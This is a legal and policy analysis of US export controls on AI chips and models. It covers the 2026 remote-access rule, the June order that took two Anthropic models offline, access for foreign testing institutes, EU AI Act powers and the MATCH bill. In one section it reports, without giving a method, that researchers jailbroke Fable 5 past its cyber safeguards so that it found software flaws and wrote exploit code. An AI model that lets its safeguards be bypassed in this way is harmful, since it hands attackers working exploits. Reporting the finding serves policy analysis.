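Singapore, Israel and the UAE were among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration on Sunday 15 November (JNS, *US, Israel among 10 countries to sign economic security declaration*). The Commerce Department released the chip rule the next day, although one copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) bears Sunday's date. The rule affected the three countries differently.

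Singapore clearly lost, because buyers there now need a licence for chips they could previously import without one, unless they belong to an American group. The likely reason is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that Singapore had investigated servers that went through its territory to Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere. Singapore's officials had helped American agents inspect the company, but the United States still imposed the new requirement.

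US rules create a problem for Israeli companies that design chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. If the designer has neither "approved" nor "authorized" status, the factory now needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot get "authorized" status, which is open only to companies from Taiwan and two groups of favoured countries, neither of which includes Israel. An Israeli designer that the US government has not already approved therefore faces immediate disruption.

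The UAE's position is less clear, but it probably lost little, if anything. Holland & Knight describes its licence requirement as new, with an exception for approved companies. Legal 500 reads the rule as preserving the favourable terms of July 2026, under which approved buyers need no licence and officials presume they will grant licences to others. Legal 500's reading fits the July announcement better, because the government would have had no reason to let selected Emirati companies receive chips "license-free" if every company there already could. The UAE also joined one of the favoured groups in July, so its chip designers are not shut out as Israel's are.

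None of this broke the San Francisco Declaration, which is not binding and does not promise anyone chips. A US official could argue that the rule protects the sensitive technologies that the signatories said were worth protecting. But Singapore signed the declaration and still did not get an exemption. The State Department organised the declaration, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for the Commerce Department to issue. A foreign government that negotiates with one department cannot assume that the others will adjust their plans.

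The rule may go further than Congress allowed. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests the department thought it needed a new law. The government argues that a data centre makes a controlled "transfer" when it starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose, even if the chips never move. This argument is stronger when officials license a shipment of chips than when they regulate a service provided on chips installed long ago. A company could test the argument by contesting a penalty, but few would risk losing their chip supply to do so.

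### What Congress could do

Congress has the constitutional power to regulate foreign trade, so it could limit any president's chip deals by statute. So far it has mostly tried to tighten controls on China.

The Remote Access Security Act would add authority over rented computing to the 2018 Act. The House of Representatives passed it in mid-January 2026 by an overwhelming majority, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The Senate had not passed it when the Commerce Department issued its own rule in November. If the bill became law, it would remove most of the legal doubt about that rule.

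Other bills would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026. It follows the procedure for arms exports, under which the government notifies Congress of a large sale and Congress can pass a resolution to block it. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but President Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him.

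According to ETV Bharat, the measures before the Senate in mid-November also included a proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips after export and the MATCH bill, which is aimed at toolmakers in allied countries. None had become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

These proposals would hardly affect a deal with an EU member state, since the licence reviews concern chips for China. In October 2025, the Senate voted to give American customers the chance to buy chips before companies sold them to China and other embargoed countries, but Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill. A future version that covered all exports would override a president's promise to Europe.

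Congress could have much more control over AI chip deals, as it does over nuclear trade. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the president must submit an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation to Congress before it can take effect, and US companies generally cannot export reactors or fuel to a country without one. The 2008 agreement with India had to go through this process. No equivalent law covers AI chips, so the president can negotiate over them without showing Congress a draft.

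### How the tariff ruling changed the bargaining

Many of the deals described earlier depended on tariffs as well as chips. Malaysia, for instance, agreed to match US restrictions in a deal that set the tariff on its goods at 19%, after President Trump had threatened 25%. The president based these tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets him "regulate" imports in an emergency. He treated the trade deficit as the emergency and set a rate for each country.

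In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that the power to tax imports belongs to Congress, and that the word "regulate" in the Act does not grant that power to the President. Three of those justices also reasoned that Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to delegate such an important power.

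The ruling did not cancel any agreement with another country, but it removed much of the tariff burden that other governments had made concessions to avoid. President Trump replaced the emergency tariffs with a temporary duty under the Trade Act of 1974, initially 10% for most countries whether or not they had made a deal. That law limits the duty to 15%, and to 150 days unless Congress extends it. A government that had accepted a long list of obligations to lower its rate to 19% could reasonably question the benefit of its deal.

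Washington can still apply pressure by imposing tariffs on a product for national security reasons, as it did for certain advanced chips in January 2026, or on a country it finds to be trading unfairly. Both kinds of tariff require an investigation first, which makes it harder to threaten a new tariff over an unrelated dispute and impose it within days. The president can still block imports altogether under the 1977 Act, but a complete ban would hurt American buyers as well.

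Chip licences come under a different statute, so the ruling did not affect them. They are now a larger share of what the United States can offer or withhold. The Court's decision changed almost nothing for governments that export little to the United States but need its chips. It mattered more to exporters such as Malaysia.

### When a federal agreement overrides state law

The federal government can override state law even with agreements that never went to Congress. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". It does not mention executive agreements, but the Supreme Court gave some of them the same precedence over state law after the United States recognised the Soviet Union in 1933.

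As part of that settlement, the Soviet government assigned to the United States its claims to certain property in America. One claim was for money that a nationalised Russian metal company had deposited with August Belmont, a New York banker. New York did not recognise foreign confiscations, but in *United States v. Belmont* (1937) the Court held that state policy could not block an agreement the president had power to make. *United States v. Pink* (1942) applied the same rule to the New York assets of a Russian insurance company.

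*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) went further, because no agreement was involved. Oregon barred foreigners from inheriting property unless their own country would let them keep it and gave Americans similar rights. This disqualified an Oregon woman's East German relatives. The federal government told the Court that the law did not unduly interfere with its diplomacy in this case, but the Court struck the law down because Oregon's judges had been using it to pass judgment on communist governments. The Court has rarely relied on this reasoning since.

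A court has a stronger basis for overriding state law when Congress has passed a statute on the subject. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions, which the president could adjust or lift as Burma's conduct changed. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court unanimously held that federal law overrode the state law, which put pressure on Burma that the president could not lift. A state that imposed its own export controls on AI chips would have the same problem with the 2018 Act.

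The most useful case for AI agreements is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families claim unpaid benefits. President Clinton had meanwhile agreed with Germany that a foundation with 10 billion marks would handle such claims. The agreement was binding, but it committed the United States only to use its "best efforts" to persuade states to respect the foundation's role. That fairly soft promise still helped defeat California's law, which the Court struck down five to four because it interfered with the president's policy.

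Five years later, *Medellín* limited the effect of these decisions. The Court said *Belmont*, *Pink* and *Garamendi* concerned the long-accepted presidential practice of settling financial claims with other countries. It would not let President Bush use them to override Texas's criminal procedure, even though the United States was bound by the ICJ's ruling.

### Whether California could make its own AI agreement

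The Constitution forbids states from making treaties. Under the Compact Clause, a state needs Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign government. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court has required consent only for agreements that increase a state's political power at the expense of the federal government, although the clause, read literally, would cover every memorandum that a governor signs abroad. In later cases about agreements between states, the Court asked whether they had created a joint body with real powers and whether each state could leave when it wished.

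California has already defended one international agreement on these grounds. The agreement links its carbon permit market with Quebec's, so companies in either place can use permits from the other. The Trump administration sued in 2019. In *United States v. California* (2020), a federal district judge held that the agreement was neither a forbidden treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent, partly because California could withdraw. The judge also rejected the argument that it interfered with federal foreign policy, even though the president had decided to leave the Paris climate agreement. The Biden administration dropped the appeal, so no higher court has reviewed the decision.

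By the same reasoning, California could probably agree with France to exchange research on AI safety and to tell each other about serious incidents, provided either side could stop. California would need consent from Congress if the two created a body that could order companies to withdraw a model. It could not promise to supply France with AI chips or to keep chips from a third country, because export licensing belongs to the federal government.

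Suppose Washington and London issue a political statement that the results of their pre-release tests should stay between the two governments. A California law adopted in September 2025 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the role of outside testers, when they release a new frontier model. A developer might argue that the federal statement excuses it from publishing.

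*Garamendi* offers this developer some support, since the Court protected a presidential policy that went beyond the exact terms of the German agreement. But that policy rested on a binding agreement in a field where presidents had acted alone for two centuries. This developer would have only a non-binding text about product safety, a subject that states commonly regulate. California's law also applies to developers wherever they are based and, unlike Oregon's in *Zschernig*, does not involve judging any foreign government. After *Medellín*, a court would almost certainly uphold California's law. The conflict may be small in any case, because the law lets developers leave out details to protect national security.

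The president cannot override state AI laws by executive order alone. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, but judges still have to find that they conflict with the Constitution or a valid federal law. Congress could create such a conflict by passing a statute that displaces state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such rules from a budget bill.

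### How firmly the United States is held to clause 1

If clause 1 says "intends to", it has no more force in American law than in international law. The Commerce Department could add the member state to its list of risky destinations and refuse every application, as long as it followed its own procedures. The State Department would probably have to report the deal to Congress, but Congress would not have to act.

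If the clause uses "shall", the president can probably agree to it alone, because the 2018 Act gives his officials discretion over licences and he would only be stating how they will use it. The member state would then have a claim in international law, but it could not realistically get an American court to order the licences. A later statute or a new president could also end the arrangement.

Approval by Congress would make the promise firmer only if Congress also passed a law requiring the Commerce Department to issue the licences. Officials could then refuse them only if the law changed. No government has obtained such a law for AI chips, and an EU member state is unlikely to be the first.

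The November rule also makes clause 1 more immediately valuable than it seemed. An ordinary European buyer still needs no licence, but a data centre in the member state does if it rents more than 758 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese companies. The United States would probably say it never meant the clause to cover those chips. The member state should settle in the text whether it does, and provide that its own duty to cooperate under clause 2 ends if the licences stop, because withholding cooperation is the only remedy it can use without Washington's agreement.

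## Who can grant or withdraw access to AI models

Once American chips are in a foreign data centre, the operator can usually keep running them even if the US government changes its licensing policy. Access to a model over the internet is much easier to withdraw, because the model stays on the developer's computers and the US government can give the developer orders. In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two of the most capable models offline worldwide. Several of the countries affected had signed AI agreements with the US government months earlier.

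### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, so they could find weaknesses in software before attackers did.

Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal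 penalties.

The US government's directive to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours of receiving the directive.

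The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and later named the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 as one such model. If so, foreign attackers could still get most of what the order denied them by using other models. But most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, and the government published none of its own.

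### Whether using a model online is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking tools to particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world. The order was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

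Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The export regulations also allow the bureau to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which raises three problems, is the most useful analysis because it works from the two powers cited in the letter, while several earlier commentators had to guess at them.

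One question is whether a model is "technology". The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one.

Another question is whether a user who sends a prompt to a model receives an export. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a "release" must reveal the technology, and that Fable 5's users never see its weights, design or source code.

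The last problem is that the regulation on military intelligence concerns only certain countries, but the order applied equally to a Chinese officer and a Norwegian civilian.

The government can reasonably reply on the question of release that rival developers can "distil" a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. However, US rules do not treat showing a foreigner a program's object code, the form a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat distillation more strictly.

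The other reply is that some of the model's answers are themselves technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack could qualify. That could justify restricting such answers, but most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with attacks. To defend a ban on all use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous requests from the rest.

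One argument made by critics of the order is also weak. The Harvard essay suggests that Fable 5 might qualify for an exemption for widely disseminated software, but Anthropic had distributed only access to the model. A company cannot easily argue both that its users never receive the technology and that it has published it.

The order therefore had a clear legal basis only for the weights, which few people outside Anthropic could access. It probably went beyond existing law where it covered ordinary online use. The House seemed to think so too, since it had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give the department power over remote use.

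The order ended before any court had ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and the government lifted it a week later. Members of Congress had also questioned the new use of export law in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A foreign government that lost access would have had even fewer options than the customer, because the Act gives it no right to a licence.

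### The terms on which access returned

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), and Fable 5 stayed offline.

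Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on releasing these and future models, and to report malicious use. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. According to Gokkoyun (2026), he wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. However, no US statute requires a developer to get approval for a model.

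Anthropic also promised US agencies more access to its most capable models before release, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but it made these promises only to the US government.

Other developers were affected without receiving an order. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that both companies needed government approval of which organisations could use their most powerful cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that. If the companies comply with such requests, the government controls access without having to defend its reading of export law in court.

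### What the removal of the control on weights changed

The export-control list had contained an entry for model weights, 4E091, since January 2025. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 146 days to perform that many operations. A companion rule extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology.

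Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, according to the congressional auditor GAO, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it would not enforce it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 removed the entry and, according to Holland & Knight, the companion rule as well. Developers can now send these weights to most allied countries without a licence, unless the government tells them they need one.

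The change left in place the powers that Lutnick used in June. An "is informed" letter can cover an item that is not on the control list, and the statute still authorizes interim controls. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau could also temporarily list a type of model in its category for items it has not yet classified, so that every developer would at least know in advance which models concern the government. WilmerHale notes that the November rule also contains a new "is informed" provision for chips, so the government has gained a quick way to stop shipments to a particular foreign buyer.

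The removal therefore does little for a government that depends on online access. It would matter more if a developer agreed to store a copy of the weights in an allied country, since whoever holds the copy can keep using it. But the developer would have little reason to take that risk, and Washington could still forbid the transfer by letter.

### "Trusted partners" at Évian

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Évian, France, three days after the order. Several delegations raised access with American officials, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. They discussed a plan to let "trusted partners" use the restricted models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. Before the order, organisations in more than 15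 countries had been using Mythos to check their systems for weaknesses.

No public G7 agreement on access appears to have followed. On 26 June, eleven days after the dinner, the United States approved its first group of partners, all American. When the order ended, everyone regained access to Fable 5, which removed the most urgent reason for a plan. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Each organisation still needed American approval, and G7 membership did not guarantee it.

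Pax Silica did not help either, although its founders had promised to try to give trusted partners access to AI technology. On 25 June, with Fable 5 still offline, the State Department held a Pax Silica event in Washington. When asked about the Anthropic order, a department representative said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said the United States was carefully managing the release of its best models so that attackers could not use them against its friends. That concern is legitimate, but it is hard to see how it justified keeping the model from those friends' security services.

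### Britain's access to unreleased models

Britain had better access than any other foreign government. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has tested many leading American models before release and helped check Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But the June order made no exception for the institute's foreign staff.

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure. The institute would no longer see them before then. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic had not given the institute the latest version of Mythos or explained why.

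The United States reversed its position in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the September measure as a request to developers. This matters legally because a company can challenge an order in court but has little to challenge in a request it chooses to follow. World trade law doesn't help in challenging such a request either. A trade panel treated Japan's informal requests to chipmakers as an export restriction in 1988, but the agreement on services has no general ban on such restrictions.

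Britain's agreements with the United States did not entitle it to the models. The two countries' institutes signed a memorandum in 2024 on joint testing and sharing information, and the 2025 Technology Prosperity Deal promised that they would work more closely. Both describe cooperation between government bodies, and neither appears to guarantee Britain access to a model before its release. Britain also has voluntary memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies provided the access, and the US government was able to interrupt it without breaking any promise to Britain.

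Narayan seemed to recognise this when Bloomberg asked how long the October arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. He added that he was very confident Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models.

Britain's experience still gives other governments a reason to build a good testing institute. The United States reversed its decision within weeks, although it had no duty to, probably in part because the British institute's work is useful to American developers. A country with nothing to offer in return would have found it harder to change the decision.

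### How the EU got access to Mythos 5

The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies to volunteer access. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about an earlier version of Mythos, but a Commission spokesperson could not say whether they would lead to access, and he avoided a question about whether the Commission had formally requested the model.

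By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that this was three months after the first selected partners got access. ENISA probably needed approval from the US government as well as Anthropic, since the government was by then reviewing the partner lists.

The Commission gained legal powers over such models on 2 August, between OpenAI's offer and ENISA's access. Only the Commission and its AI Office hold these powers, so ENISA's access probably came through negotiation. But Anthropic knew by September that the Commission could make its own demands, which may have helped ENISA get access.

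### What the AI Act allows the Commission to demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its rules for developers of these models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026.

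The European Commission would normally begin with Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which lets it require a developer to hand over technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If this isn't enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. For these evaluations, the Commission can demand access through the online interface that customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry them out.

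A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €60 billion, the maximum would be €1.8 billion. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall its model.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission cannot use Article 92 to demand the access that the example deal promises, 30 days before a model's release. The Commission also normally has no claim to a model that its developer never offers in the EU. Mythos 5 is a harder case, because supplying a model to even a few European organisations may count as placing it on the EU market.

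The second limit is that the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model adapted for an army and supplied to nobody else would fall outside the Act. The exclusion depends on what a system is used for, not on why a government wants to restrict it, so Washington cannot take a commercial product such as Fable 5 out of the Act by calling it a security risk.

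### If Washington tells a company to refuse

Suppose an American developer sells a model across Europe, and the EU's AI Office asks to examine the model's safeguards. The US government then tells the developer not to show them to foreign officials.

If the US government acts by letter under its export regulations, the developer faces conflicting legal duties, because the American order and the Commission's request under the AI Act both remain in force. EU law has no general exemption for companies that a foreign government has forbidden to comply, although the Commission could take the order into account when it sets a fine. The EU's "blocking statute" bars European companies from obeying certain American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran, but it does not cover AI export controls.

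The developer would probably obey the US government. Its offices, most of its staff and the model itself are in the United States, where wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Commission could fine the developer or restrict the model in Europe, which would cost the developer money but would not give the AI Office access.

If the US government only makes a request, as it did over Britain, no American law would stop the developer from complying with Article 92. The developer could not say that it had no choice, so the Commission's threat of a fine would be much more effective. The US government could respond by turning its request into an order, but it would have to rely on the disputed reading of export law that it used in June.

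The AI Act therefore cannot make a US instruction ineffective, but it can make obeying one expensive for a company that wants to sell in Europe. The Commission had not tried this by early December 2026. How far it would go is uncertain, because it would be penalising an American company for following its own government's orders while the EU was asking Washington for reliable access to chips.

### A member state's own testing deal

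The AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. A national AI security institute therefore cannot use the Act to demand access to a model from its developer. It can still test a model if the developer agrees, because voluntary testing is not enforcement.

It is less clear whether the member state may promise the United States such testing in a binding agreement. Under the case law that began with the lorry-drivers' treaty, a state needs EU authorisation if the agreement could affect common EU rules. The Commission could argue that the Act already largely covers the evaluation of these models, and that secret agreements would leave national governments knowing more about a model than the regulator does. The member state could answer that the Act does not regulate testing before release, and that its agreement would not change what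 a developer must do to sell in the EU.

The member state has the better argument as long as its institute only tests models and gives advice. The state would lose that argument if it promised that a model that passed the institute's tests would face no further checks in its market, because that can be decided only under EU rules.

The Commission can also obtain much of the information that such a deal keeps secret. If the institute shares its findings with the developer, as testers usually do, the Commission can ask the developer for them under Article 91 once the model is on the EU market. The developer did not sign the agreement between the two governments, so it cannot cite it as a reason to refuse.

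### Three kinds of access compared

| Basis of access | Who can end it | How fast | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law: the EU's AI Act | The EU, by amending the Act; in practice also the US, by an order to the developer | Years for an amendment, hours for a US order | The Commission can fine the developer or restrict its model in the EU |
| Bilateral arrangement: Britain and the US | Either government | At once if the text is non-binding; after notice if a treaty requires it | Diplomacy; for a treaty, also a claim in international law and countermeasures |
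| Company goodwill: OpenAI's offer to the Commission | The developer; the US, by an order or request | At once, unless a contract sets a notice period | None, unless a contract promises access |

The US government can interrupt all three kinds of access because the developers are American. Legal access is still the most secure, because only it lets a foreign authority penalise the developer for a refusal. The three work best together. A government with a good institute and a contract with the developer can learn about a model before its release, and EU law can then penalise the developer for cutting off regulators once the model is on sale.

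### Clauses 3 and 4 of the example deal

Under Clause 3, the member state's institute may test US models, but the United States may be unable to deliver this access because companies own the models and no US statute obliges them to admit foreign testers. If the clause uses "intend to", the member state has roughly what Britain had in September. If it uses "shall", the United States would break international law by blocking the tests, but the member state would still depend on each developer to open its systems. The member state should therefore ask the US government for a narrower promise, that US officials will neither require a licence for the institute's tests nor ask developers to refuse them. It also needs a separate contract with each developer.

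The 30 days also need more careful wording. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days with a new frontier model before they release it to trusted partners. If American officials used all 30 days and insisted on finishing first, the institute would have no time left before that release. The clause should say whether the two governments test at the same time. It should also define "release", because a model such as Mythos 5 may reach selected organisations and never go on general sale.

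The secrecy promise is lawful only to the extent that EU law allows the member state to keep it. A ban on sharing results with "other states" does not literally cover the Commission, which is not a state, but American officials might read it more broadly. An express exception for disclosures that EU law requires would remove this ambiguity and protect the member state from having to break either its secrecy promise or its EU obligations.

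Clause 4, on smuggling intelligence, is sounder because the two governments hold the information themselves and no company has to cooperate. The AI Act does not regulate the exchange, nor does it apply to an AI system that the intelligence services use exclusively for national security work. It could apply if customs officers used the same system for ordinary inspections. The practical risk is that the member state's analysts come to rely on an American model to search the data. An order like the one in June would cut off their access overnight, even though clause 4 remained in force, so they should keep an alternative that runs on their own computers.

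## Proposals for common export and access rules

Governments that negotiate separately for American chips and models end up with different terms, and Washington can change any buyer's terms without consulting the others. Common rules might make the terms more equal and harder to change. The main proposals differ in who would write the rules: the United States alone, a group of supplier countries, the EU, or a body open to every government.

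### Tiers set by one supplier

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but divided countries into three groups that determined how easily exporters could get a licence or an exemption.

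Companies in the United States and 18 allied countries would face no national limit. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo would get almost no chips. Every other country, including India, Israel, Singapore and most EU members, would have a national cap of 790 million points of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 49,900 Nvidia H100s at 15,824 points each.

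Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap. A company that passed a US security review could get its own allowance, which would grow to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. A government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and security. The rule therefore left room for bilateral deals, but the United States had set in advance what governments had to agree to and what they would get in return.

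The rule also introduced the control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence only to transfer these weights outside the favoured countries, and models less powerful than the best ones anyone could download would have been exempt.

The rule's main advantage was that its terms were public and general. Every country in the middle group had the same cap and could read in the rule what would raise it, whereas the Gulf states and Malaysia later had to bargain to find out what would get them more chips. But India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Malta.

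The rule also divided the EU, with ten member states in the favoured group and 17 in the capped one. Data centres in Poland had to share a national cap, which did not apply to those in Germany. Goods normally move freely between the two countries, but a German company would have had to comply with the American limit before sending chips to Poland. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, objected that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally. The Commission told Washington that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

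The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, partly because, it said, the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Complaints from partner countries may have contributed to the decision, but no partner had the power to stop the rule, and a later US government could bring it back.

### The MATCH bill's deadline for allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is about chipmaking tools. Congress, rather than a group of states, would set a standard and a deadline for allies to adopt it. If they missed the deadline, Washington could apply the standard to their companies.

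Supporters of the MATCH Act point to a gap between American and allied rules. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are barred from servicing equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Chinese factories can therefore keep running machines they could no longer buy.

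Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April. Its deadline for allies would run from the day the bill became law. Later that month he offered a replacement, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for the Foreign Affairs Committee to consider. The replacement gives allies more time and softens some of the demands.

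| Step | Original bill | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| US officials open talks with allied suppliers | At once | At once |
| They identify the tools and Chinese factories that matter most | By day 60 | By day 90 |
| They report to Congress on the talks | By day 90 | By day 120 |
| They certify that all allies have matched US controls, or list those that have not | By day 150 | By day 240 |
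| They may extend that deadline once | By up to 90 days | By up to 60 days |
| Licence applications for restricted tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Repairs at restricted factories | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed, with no set policy |
| The law expires | After five years | After five years |

Suppose the bill became law on 20 December 2026. Under the original text, US officials would have until 19 May 2027 to certify that the Netherlands, Japan and every other allied supplier had adopted the controls. The substitute would give them until 17 August, or 16 October with the full extension. They could extend the deadline only if an allied government was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt the controls. If any ally failed to match the controls in time, the United States would have to restrict that country's exports itself.

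To pass, an ally would need countrywide controls on sales to China of any "chokepoint" tool, meaning one that China and the other listed adversaries cannot make in large numbers at a quality close to the market leader's. It would also need to restrict almost all supplies to factories making advanced chips. It would not have to copy American law, because controls with "the same practical effect" would be enough. Foreign companies' existing factories in China, such as Samsung's, would be exempt from the countrywide controls.

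If an ally passed but later weakened its controls, the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days of finding out. The substitute counts lenient licensing as weakening controls, so although Dutch officials would still decide on ASML's licences, American officials would judge whether they had granted too many.

Both texts give the United States several ways to control machines made in the Netherlands. It could claim jurisdiction over any machine that contains some American content or a chip presumably designed or made using American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. The United States could also stop American suppliers from providing essential parts. ASML is vulnerable to this because a subsidiary in California makes its deep ultraviolet light sources.

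The bill would therefore replace the unpublished 2023 understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan with a standard that Washington sets alone. The substitute also suggests removing licence exemptions for allied suppliers. These could include the exception that let the Dutch government take back licensing of two ASML models in 2024.

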